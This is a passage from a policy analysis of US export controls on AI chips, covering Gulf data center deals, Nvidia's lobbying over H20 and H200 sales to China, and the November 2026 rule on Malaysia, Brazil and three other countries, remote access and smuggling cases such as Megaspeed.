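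The Commerce Department named security and reporting conditions in its statement on Humain and G42. Under the March draft, as Alper and Nellis described it, Washington would have asked for assurances, inspections and perhaps investment, but not power. BIS does not mention electricity in the summary of its November 2026 rule either. Investment has come closer than energy to being a written criterion, since it appeared in a draft regulation. Washington has also asked for money more directly, by seeking a share of the revenue from chip sales to China.

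A state with spare energy seems to gain access through American companies. A cloud company that can't get enough electricity in the US looks for a country that has some to spare, then applies for a license to send chips there. Officials then judge an application from a company they already know, such as Microsoft, rather than from a state they may distrust. The order of approvals in the UAE fits this account, since Microsoft and Oracle got theirs before G42, although G42 was building the campus.

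American users also get a large share of the capacity in the Gulf deals. As in the UAE's draft agreement, they can have most of the chips approved for Qatar, up to 200,000 of the 300,000. In Humain's October expansion, 50 of the 84 megawatts are for a single unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). Spare power does bring chips into a country under these deals, but Americans will use most of them.

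## Did lobbying open China to American AI chips?

Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, but by January 2026 it was considering sales of the H200, a chip nearly seven times as powerful. The security and capital explanations would not have predicted this change, since the US government treats China as its main rival in AI and Chinese buyers have not promised to build data centers in America. Nvidia lobbied hard to keep selling to China, which makes this a natural case in which to look for the effect of lobbying. But the US and Chinese governments were also bargaining over tariffs and rare earths in those months, so diplomacy may account for some of what looks like Nvidia's influence.

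### From the H20 ban to the H200 rule

Nvidia's H20, with a TPP of 2,368, complied with the October 2023 limits. On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the chip to China anyway. Huang had attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida, a few days earlier, and NPR had just reported that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the chip. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter.

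The ban lasted three months. Huang met Trump again in July, and on July 14 Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licenses. Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the chips it was now willing to license. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down.

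A government that takes a share of the revenue has a reason to approve more sales, which makes its security judgments harder to trust. The legal basis was also doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for license applications. In practice, little money was involved, since Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15% of that is about $7.5 million.

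On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25%. This time it would collect its share through a tariff, which Trump imposed on January 14, 2026, on certain advanced chips that pass through the United States on their way to another country. BIS's rule on the H200, which took effect the next day, requires the chips to stop in the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan incurs the tariff. BIS also requires testing on American soil, but a laboratory in Taiwan could test the chips just as well, so the detour makes more sense as a way to collect money than as a safeguard.

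### What the January rule required

BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips within its limits for case-by-case review. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds them:

| | Limit | Nvidia H200 | AMD MI325X | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | Below 21,000 | 15,832 | 20,919 | About 36,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Below 6,500 | 4,800 | 6,000 | 8,000 |

AMD's chip falls below the TPP limit by less than half a percent. Officials evidently looked at what the two companies had to sell and set the limit just above it. Lobbying would explain why the rules fit the industry's products so closely, but officials who wanted to keep the newest generation of chips out of China, and were content to allow sales of the previous one, might have chosen the same limits.

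The cap on shipments to China is more generous than it first appears, because BIS sets it at half the total shipped to American customers since the product first went on sale. If American customers have bought a million H200s, China can have 500,000, even if the Americans have since moved on to newer chips. The allowance stops growing once Americans stop buying the chip. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would get no allowance because it would have no American sales.

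The exporter's promise not to delay American orders covers all its advanced chips, including newer ones. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not divert foundry capacity from chips for American customers, who were competing with China for TSMC's output. Neither promise has much to do with how a Chinese buyer would use an H200.

Other conditions do concern how the chips are used. The exporter must confirm that they are not for military purposes or weapons programs, and describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list the buyer's intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The buyer may not pass models trained on the chips to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.

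Most of this depends on what a Chinese company tells an American one. BIS wrote that it would routinely check the certifications, but it can't inspect a data center in Shanghai unless the Chinese government cooperates. The independent laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale. It can confirm that a chip sold as an H200 is one, which stops Nvidia from shipping something stronger under the same name, but it can't find out who will use the chip.

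BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned data centers outside China and did not explain why. Treating them more strictly than data centers in China is odd on security grounds, because American officials could inspect a site in Germany more easily than one in Shanghai. The difference makes more sense if the rule was meant to carry out Trump's announcement, which was about customers in China.

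### What China let in

On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced the return of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied this. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying H20s, and in September they reportedly told large technology firms to stop ordering another chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.

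The H200 met similar resistance. In January 2026, Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that the chip was not permitted. Later that month Beijing cleared some purchases by large companies, reportedly including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Chinese companies therefore needed approval from both Washington and Beijing, and Beijing's was sometimes harder to get.

Deliveries began months after the American rule took effect. Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by late August 2026 but still forecast no data center revenue there, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*. Sales exceeded that forecast. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25, and then stopped shipping them.

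That quarter's sales were small by two measures. NVIDIA reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the same quarter, so the licensed Chinese sales were about 2% of the total. And if each chip cost $30,000, which is an assumption, $2.4 billion would have bought:

$2.4 billion ÷ $30,000 = 80,000 chips

This is about 9% of the 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS had approved for China by May.

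Washington approved the sale of far more computing power to China, its main rival, than it had recently planned to allow Poland, a NATO ally, under ordinary licenses. If all of the approved chips were H200s, they would total about 13.9 billion TPP, nearly 18 times what the Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-tier country such as Poland buy under those licenses in three years.

Colette Kress, who was standing in as Nvidia's chief executive after Huang resigned in mid-November, did not explain why the shipments had stopped or whether they would resume. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, notes that the company also left Chinese data center revenue out of its next forecast. The cause could have been weak demand, pressure from Beijing or caution in Nvidia's boardroom. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that "national security dynamics"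 were changing its market, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The board had just set up a committee on national security and export controls. A Beijing analyst quoted by Tao and Chi (2026), in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*, predicted that the committee might lead Nvidia to restrict itself. (Despite that headline, the board reinstated Huang on November 23.)

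### What Nvidia spent and whom it reached

Nvidia spent little on federal lobbying until 2025. Its spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.95 million in 2025, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Nvidia spent $6.19 million in total from December 2022 through 2025, so only about $600,000 of that came before 2024.

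Quarterly figures make it possible to compare the spending with the decisions. They come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*, Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), the investor data service Quiver Quantitative, the company's own filing for early 2026 and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*:

| Quarter | Nvidia's reported lobbying | What happened to its sales |
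|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | Nearly $1 million | Biden issues the Diffusion Rule |
| April–June 2025 | $620,000 | Washington restricts the H20 and abandons the Diffusion Rule |
| July–September 2025 | $1.9 million | Washington agrees to license the H20 |
| October–December 2025 | $1.46 million | Trump announces H200 sales |
| January–March 2026 | $1.29 million | BIS eases its review policy for the H200 |
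| April–June 2026 | $1.25 million | BIS continues to approve chips for China |

Nvidia spent the least on lobbying in the three months before the July 2025 reversal on the H20, when its spending should have peaked if money had driven the decisions. Spending rose in the quarter of the reversal. That increase might have helped with the H200, but it can hardly explain the promise of H20 licenses, which came only two weeks into the quarter.

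Nvidia was not an especially big spender either. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than five times as much. Anthropic, which has publicly supported strict chip controls on China, spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, more than Nvidia. It also lobbied on many other subjects, including copyright and defense procurement, so these totals do not directly compare the two companies' lobbying on China. Still, a company can evidently outspend Nvidia without getting the export policy it wants.

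NVIDIA's (2026) first-quarter filing lists five in-house lobbyists, four of whom had worked in government. One had been legislative director for Michael McCaul, a senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had worked in the first Trump White House. On trade, the company lobbied both chambers of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury Departments, the National Security Council and two other White House offices. The filing gives a single spending total for all issues, from export controls to energy and workforce training, so outsiders cannot tell how much went toward lobbying for chip sales to China.

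This makes the best-known figure hard to interpret. On December 1, 2026, CBS News reported that the lobbying effort Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run cost nearly $10.5 million. The money was not all Nvidia's, because Teter also helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group whose board he has long served on. A summary that appears to draw on the CBS report, Turner (2026), in *Brian Mast*, puts the association's 2025 spending at $1.8 million, its highest ever.

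Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not make the total add up. Nvidia's own team reported $4.97 million for 2025, which leaves:

$10.5 million − $4.97 million − $1.8 million ≈ $3.7 million

CBS may have included some of 2026, since Nvidia spent $2.54 million in the first half of that year. It may also have added fees that outside firms reported separately, such as the $120,000 that BGR Government Affairs reported from Nvidia for the last quarter of 2025. Doing so would probably count the same money twice, because a company's own total is supposed to include what it pays outside lobbyists. Until someone explains the gap, $10.5 million is best treated as an upper estimate for two organizations that lobbied on many issues. Nvidia's own spending was roughly $5 million a year.

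The allegations about Teter's conduct matter more than the sum. Turner reports that a former official of the association told CBS that Teter had co-opted it to fight stricter controls on sales to China. If so, Congress heard Nvidia's position as the view of a whole industry, including companies that sell no AI chips. The association also honored Lutnick at an event in March, while his department was handling license applications from the association's members.

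Huang's access to the president mattered more than any of this. Few executives can put their case to Trump in person, and Huang did so before both big decisions. Lobbying filings don't assign a value to such visits. On December 3, 2025, five days before the H200 announcement, Huang met Trump and, separately, a group of Republican senators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*. Some senators called the discussion productive, while others, including John Kennedy of Louisiana, remained skeptical. Democrats, who were not invited, wanted Huang to testify in public. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) describes visiting the White House and flattering the president as part of how technology companies now operate in Washington.

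### Two bills in Congress

Nvidia won a partial lobbying victory in Congress in 2025. On the day Huang met the senators, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had left the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority for chips, out of the annual defense bill. But six weeks later, BIS included a similar condition in its H200 rule.

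The company has had more trouble with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced after Trump's H200 announcement. As introduced, the bill would treat sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries much like arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress, which would then have 30 days to pass a resolution blocking the sale. A president could veto the resolution, so the bill's most certain effects would be to delay sales and publicize them. Publicity could still matter a great deal, because outsiders learn about licenses months later, if at all.

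*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that House members added the measure to the fiscal 2027 defense bill in July 2026, and that Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to have it removed or weakened. Senator Warren pressed Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations. Congress had not settled the bill by early December.

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to equip advanced chips with location verification, so that officials could tell when chips had reached a prohibited destination. Industry groups opposed it. But according to a Newsroom America summary, *MIT Technology Review* found that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's backers, that the tracking was technically feasible.

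The opposition may still have been honest, since a requirement can be feasible and yet costly or bad for business. This one was particularly bad for business in China. When the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, it pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. A chip that reports its location to an American company would be hard to sell in China, however well the system worked. So Nvidia had a commercial reason to oppose a safeguard that would have strengthened the security case for its own exports.

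### Would older chips keep China dependent?

Defenders of the sales say that selling the chips serves American security. Developers program Nvidia's chips with its CUDA platform, and moving that work to Huawei's chips takes time and money. Huang argues that most Chinese companies will not bother to switch as long as they can buy good Nvidia chips. Lutnick repeated his argument in July 2025, saying that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In their view, Huawei then loses customers whose money and complaints would help it improve, while Nvidia earns money to spend on its next generation of chips. Washington also keeps the option of cutting China off later.

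The argument is strongest where Chinese buyers can choose between American and Huawei chips, but critics reply that most can't, because Huawei makes too few. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's total output of AI computing power was about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and that the share would shrink after that. A Chinese company that buys 50,000 H200s probably could not have bought 50,000 Huawei chips instead, so the purchase adds computing power it would otherwise have lacked without taking sales from Huawei. The Chinese government can also keep subsidizing Huawei in the meantime.

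Chinese officials limited purchases of the H20 and H200 as though they feared the dependence that Huang described, which suggests that such dependence could develop. But the limits also prevent it, because a government determined to avoid relying on American chips will allow in only as many as it needs while its own industry catches up.

The American conditions don't fit the theory very well either. To make a customer dependent, a seller would normally offer a low price and a reliable supply. Washington added a 25% charge, put Chinese buyers behind American ones and capped total sales. A company that might lose its supplier whenever the politics change has good reason to keep a second one. The terms look like a compromise between officials who accepted Huang's argument, officials who distrusted it and a president who wanted a share of the money.

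### What would show influence?

Lobbying explains the 2025 decision only if the decision would have been different without Nvidia's lobbying. A meeting between an executive and a president does not show this, since presidents ignore much of the advice they get. Nobody can test it directly, but it would be strong evidence if officials changed their position after hearing the company's case when nothing else had changed, or if they overrode staff who had studied the risk and objected.

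The H20 only partly meets the first of these tests. Neither the chip nor China's armed forces changed between April and July 2025. Huang lobbied during that period, and officials then used his argument to defend the sale. But China had also restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in April, which gave Washington a pressing reason to offer something in return. If Lutnick's account is right, the sale was a concession to China, and pleasing Nvidia was incidental. The lobbying and the magnet restrictions may have worked together, because a president who had come to believe the sale was harmless would have found it easy to trade.

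Diplomacy explains the H200 sales less well. Trump announced them about five weeks after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and Reuters describes the licensing arrangement as negotiated between Washington and Beijing. But Chinese officials spent the following weeks obstructing purchases, and turning the chip away at customs would be strange if Beijing had bargained hard for it. Beijing may have cared more about having the option to buy the chips than about the chips themselves, but Nvidia clearly wanted the sales. Reuters notes that the January rule followed months of lobbying by Huang.

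Some evidence also suggests that political appointees overrode career staff. Besides the reports that Kessler hurried BIS staff over H200 licenses, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* quotes a source who said that cases "died inside Commerce", and reports that the department's investigators turned to the FBI. If that is true, Nvidia may have benefited from lax enforcement as well as looser rules. But the sources are anonymous, and neither account establishes the officials' motives.

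Sworn testimony could help. AP's *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026) reports that senators will question Lutnick about the sales, and the hearing is due on December 17. Call logs, drafts of the January rule and the recommendations of the Defense and State Departments would be more useful than another denial. If the draft limits rose to 21,000 after a call from AMD, for instance, that would be much better evidence than the final number.

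Nvidia's lobbying probably influenced both decisions, the one on the H200 more than the one on the H20. It seems to have worked mainly by persuading Trump, whose officials then had wide legal discretion to carry out his decisions. The amount Nvidia spent is the weakest evidence of this influence, because the result might well have been the same if the company had spent nothing on registered lobbyists and Huang had still been able to see the president. Critics of money in politics nonetheless tend to stress the growth in Nvidia's spending, and Issue One asserts that big technology companies' spending "paid off".

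### What tariff exemptions suggest

A better-documented case comes from Trump's first term. When the United States put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019, American importers could ask the US Trade Representative, the president's trade negotiator, to exempt particular products. Officials had wide discretion, as they do with chip licenses, but they published their decisions, including refusals, so economists could test for political favoritism.

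*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee, Megginson and colleagues, 2025) examined 7,015 applications for tariff exemptions from publicly listed companies, of which officials approved 1,022, or about 15%. Allowing for other differences between applicants, it estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Republicans raised a company's chance of approval by about 4 percentage points, while the same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by about 3. Starting from the average, a company's chance would be roughly 19% with the additional Republican donations and roughly 11% with the additional Democratic ones.

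Donations therefore seem to have helped, although about four in five applications from the favored companies would still have failed. Supporting Democrats went with fewer approvals. If donations only reflected how well a company was run or how much it cared about the outcome, giving to either party should have gone with more. This suggests that officials rewarded supporters and punished opponents, but does not prove it, since companies that give to different parties may differ in ways the data did not capture.

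The study makes favoritism in chip licensing more plausible, because it concerns the same president and a similar kind of discretion. But its estimates don't apply here, because it measured donations and the evidence about Nvidia mostly concerns lobbying and personal access. Nvidia has since formed a political action committee, through which employees can donate to candidates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC*. Later decisions may therefore allow a closer comparison.

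A chip license for China also has powerful opponents in both parties, whereas an exemption for an imported bicycle part affects few people besides the importer and its competitors. Officials could grant such an exemption as a favor to a friend without anyone in the Pentagon objecting. The exemption did the country little harm, so under Grossman and Helpman's model a small contribution could outweigh that harm.

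Researchers could not simply repeat the study for chips. Fotak and colleagues compared thousands of applications from companies with different political ties, whereas Nvidia and AMD make nearly all the chips at issue. AMD got the same 15% arrangement as Nvidia in August 2025 and the same kind of access for its MI325X in January 2026, though Huang was far more prominent in the campaign. That suggests the lobbying changed policy for the whole industry rather than earning Nvidia special treatment. The buyers are more varied, and the license records that Congress released in November 2026 name some of them. But Chinese companies cannot legally donate to American candidates, so a study of buyers would have to measure some other kind of influence.

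### How much do Nvidia's defeats count?

Nvidia has also failed several times to get the policy it wanted. It could not stop the Diffusion Rule in January 2025 or the H20 restriction that April. It wanted to sell China a reduced version of its newest chips, the Blackwell generation, but the White House said in November 2025 that it was not interested in allowing Blackwell sales there. A year later, BIS restricted remote access and extended the license requirement to five more countries, despite the industry's efforts to keep those markets open.

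The November 2026 rule is evidence against a simple version of the lobbying explanation, in which Nvidia could dictate policy. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and Nvidia had reported lobbying both of them on export controls earlier that year. Nvidia had more to lose from the rule than from a ban on H200s in China, because the affected countries and rented data centers could have taken its newest chips as well as its older ones.

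However, a defeat shows only that lobbying was not enough. If Nvidia had stayed silent, the controls might have been tighter or come sooner, just as its victories might have happened anyway. Huang had also resigned about a week before the rule took effect in November 2026. The loss of his personal access probably did not cause the rule, because officials would have needed longer than a week to write something so complicated, but it could have affected when they chose to release it.

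Nvidia's lobbying on China succeeded for older chips, which officials could describe as harmless, at times when Trump wanted a deal with Beijing or a share of the revenue. It failed when the company asked to sell its newest chips, and when officials outside the Commerce Department took over the drafting.

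## Why did Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries lose license-free access?

Until November 19, 2026, a company in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil could order any number of Nvidia's best chips without a license, unless the headquarters test applied to it. A rule that took effect that day ended license-free access for all but American companies. It also removed the Diffusion Rule's country tiers and restricted how much computing power data centers outside the United States can rent to Chinese firms. Smuggling through Southeast Asia gave officials a good security reason to act there, but that reason does not obviously apply to Brazil.

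### What changed in the five countries

BIS wrote that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Elsewhere in the rule it made the stronger claim that the risk was "unacceptable", and it gave no measure for either. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS published no country-by-country evidence. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), Commerce Secretary Lutnick made the determination. Lutnick can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

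The exemption for American companies covers any buyer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian subsidiary of Microsoft can therefore install H200s without a license in Johor, Southeast Asia's fastest-growing data center hub, but a local cloud company can't.

Local chip designers also face stricter rules. When a designer orders an advanced chip from a foreign factory, the factory must presume it is a controlled AI chip unless someone shows otherwise. BIS reduced the ways to overcome this presumption for designers in places where AI chips require a license, which now include Singapore and Malaysia.

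BIS also warned governments that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have until December 21 to arrive, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of work by the chip research firm of that name.

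### From owned chips to rented ones

BIS's May 2026 guidance on the headquarters test had already addressed Chinese companies that own chips abroad. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the license requirement for their foreign subsidiaries had been "in place since 2023". Quartz described the issue as whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had obtained such chips anyway. Crowell & Moring advised companies that might have broken the rule to consider disclosing it voluntarily.

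The guidance did not cover rentals. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that by early August a US agency was examining how Chinese AI firms legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. Tom's Hardware, in *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, expected officials to share a draft rule with industry as soon as September.

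These reports came about three months before Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. The scandal that forced him out may have sped up the rule, but officials were already working on remote access. It is less clear when they chose the five countries.

### How the remote access control works

The control covers data centers in every foreign country, including close partners such as Germany. It would apply, for example, to a German cloud company that wanted to buy 5,000 H200s for a data center in Frankfurt and rent some of them to a developer in Beijing.

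The seller needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the data center will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company covered by the headquarters test. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that this is highly probable, so the seller can't protect itself by not asking. The Beijing developer can't avoid the control by renting through a Singapore subsidiary, because the parent's headquarters counts.

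"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. In H200s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The German company could rent out at most 757 H200s or 333 of the newer B200s. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for a large training run, 757 H200s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a Chinese developer can't train a frontier model on the chips that remain freely available at one site.

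Several data centers count as one if they are "linked", which Morrison Foerster explains as being networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the German company rented out 500 H200s in Frankfurt and 500 in Munich, and the sites were linked, it would be over the limit. A developer could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated companies. This would work poorly for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would be workable for running an existing one for customers. BIS wants to restrict both training and running advanced models, and the threshold is less effective at restricting running them.

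The control also covers changes after the purchase. If the German company bought its chips for local customers and took on the Beijing developer a year later, it would need a license then. Building the chips into a German server would not remove this requirement, because the usual exemption for foreign-made products with a small share of American content does not apply.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people are shown, because it does not consider them the same security threat. The exemption may be hard to police because chips that train a recommender system can also train a chatbot, so an operator would have to know what its customer was running.

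BIS will review applications case by case. A Chinese company that wants to own a data center in Frankfurt still faces a presumption of denial, so it now has a better chance of renting many chips there than of buying them.

| Who runs the data center, and where | If it rents little or nothing to Chinese firms | If it rents them more than 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company in Malaysia | License | License |
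| An American company in Malaysia | No license, but reporting requirements | License |
| A German company in Germany | No license | License |
| Any of these in the United States | No license | No license |

The last row shows a surprising gap. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. American officials can at least inspect those sites.

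### Were the earlier rentals legal?

A data center that was already providing this much computing power to Chinese firms has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily take back chips that are already in Johor, but it can block the operator's next order. A data center that can't replace its chips will soon lose customers to competitors.

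BIS also suggested that some past arrangements of this kind were already unlawful. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014. In Wiley's view, data centers were free to serve Chinese customers remotely until November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, goes further and argues that most of the Malaysian trade was a system the US government had chosen for good reasons.

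BIS has a better case where the Chinese customer was the real owner of the chips. The 2009 opinion covered providing computing power as a service, not selling chips, and a sale to a Chinese company through a nominal buyer would have failed the headquarters test. But an operator that owned its chips and relied on BIS's published position has a good defense, and it would be unfair to treat it like a nominal buyer.

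### How strong is the evidence of diversion?

Renting chips was generally legal, so evidence of diversion has to show that chips physically went to a forbidden destination. In December 2025 the Justice Department broke up a network that had used false paperwork and routes through Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore to move more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China, according to Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*.

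*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes larger cases of alleged smuggling. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok firm, OBON, reportedly received at least about $2.5 billion worth of them. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while Thailand's data centers have a few hundred megawatts in total. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, an early Nvidia cloud partner, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation.

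The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral, which makes it unclear who controlled the chips. Huang resigned from Nvidia after admitting to an affair with a Megaspeed executive. US officials suspect the executive of being a Chinese spy, which Huang disputes.

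Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them, but could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

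American officials opened their investigation in 2024, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records. More than a year later, on November 23, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) reported that BIS had added the company to its Entity List, a blacklist of firms that need a license for controlled goods. BIS posted the notice hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026).

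The listing covers seven firms, three each in Singapore and Malaysia and one in Thailand, and sets a presumption of denial for license applications. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that diversion had occurred. The Singaporean and American investigations are continuing, according to Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026).

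Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, much more than in any single case. That would be about 750,000 chips at the Middle East Institute's rate of 500,000 per gigawatt. Part of their evidence is a mismatch in customs records. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and as an import from Taiwan in China's. By value, China reports 75 times more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China.

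The mismatch alone proves little, because the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues reply that the Malaysian and Indonesian shipments average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for an ordinary server. They put the suspicious trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion for 2026. If each server cost $400,000 and held eight chips:

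$11 billion ÷ $400,000 × 8 = 220,000 chips

That is less than a third of 750,000. The rest must come from other years or from the firm's private data, which outsiders can't check. The public figures make large-scale diversion likely but don't establish the 1.5-gigawatt total.

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The estimate supports restricting rentals, but it combines smuggling with remote access, which was mostly legal, so it can't show how much diversion took place in any of the five countries.

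### Does the evidence fit all five?

| Country | Public evidence of diversion |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Megaspeed's headquarters, the Aperia prosecution, the network broken up in 2025 |
| Malaysia | Megaspeed's subsidiaries, the same network, suspicious customs records |
| Thailand | OBON, a Megaspeed subsidiary |
| Indonesia | Suspicious customs records |
| Brazil | None in these cases or estimates |

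Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand clearly belong on a list of places where smuggling is a concern. Indonesia's case is thinner and depends mostly on the price of servers. (One of the firms BIS listed in Malaysia, PT Megaspeed International, has the prefix that Indonesian companies use.)

Even for the first three, the number of cases is an imperfect guide. A country that imports many chips will have more smuggling than one that imports few, even if its companies are equally honest. A fairer measure would be the share of chips that go missing, which BIS has not published. Bureaucracy Times also points out that being a trading hub does not establish that a country tolerates diversion.

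Brazil is far from these routes, and BIS listed none of the seven Megaspeed firms as located there. Officials may have feared that Brazil would become a route like Malaysia. They may also have worried about Chinese companies using chips in Brazil, since TikTok, whose parent ByteDance is based in Beijing, announced a large data center in the state of Ceará in 2025. But the remote access control already covers such use worldwide. Another possibility is that officials have intelligence they can't publish.

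In 2025 Trump put 50% tariffs on many Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. This dispute may also be a reason Brazil lost license-free access, but the tariffs aren't evidence that it was.

Some places with a record of smuggling are not among the five because they already needed a license. Hong Kong, for instance, counts as part of China. India's absence is harder to explain, because Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian drug company had sent Russia about $300 million of servers with advanced AI chips, yet Indian buyers still need no license. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source of diverted chips is re-export from the United States itself, which no list of foreign countries can fix.

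### How governments and companies responded

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data center operators to follow the new rules, but said Malaysia had not yet received evidence that their tenants had re-exported chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). "We cannot simply accuse," he said. Malaysia was already investigating Megaspeed's local unit, and it then announced a wider review of chip shipments with help from customs, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

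On December 1 Johari told parliament that he had asked Washington for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. Malaysian officials lacked complete records of their own, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The request is reasonable, but it strengthens the American case, because a government that doesn't know who has the chips can't tell when they leave the country. Malaysia has also ordered the operators of its 117 approved data center projects not to do business with the seven blacklisted firms.

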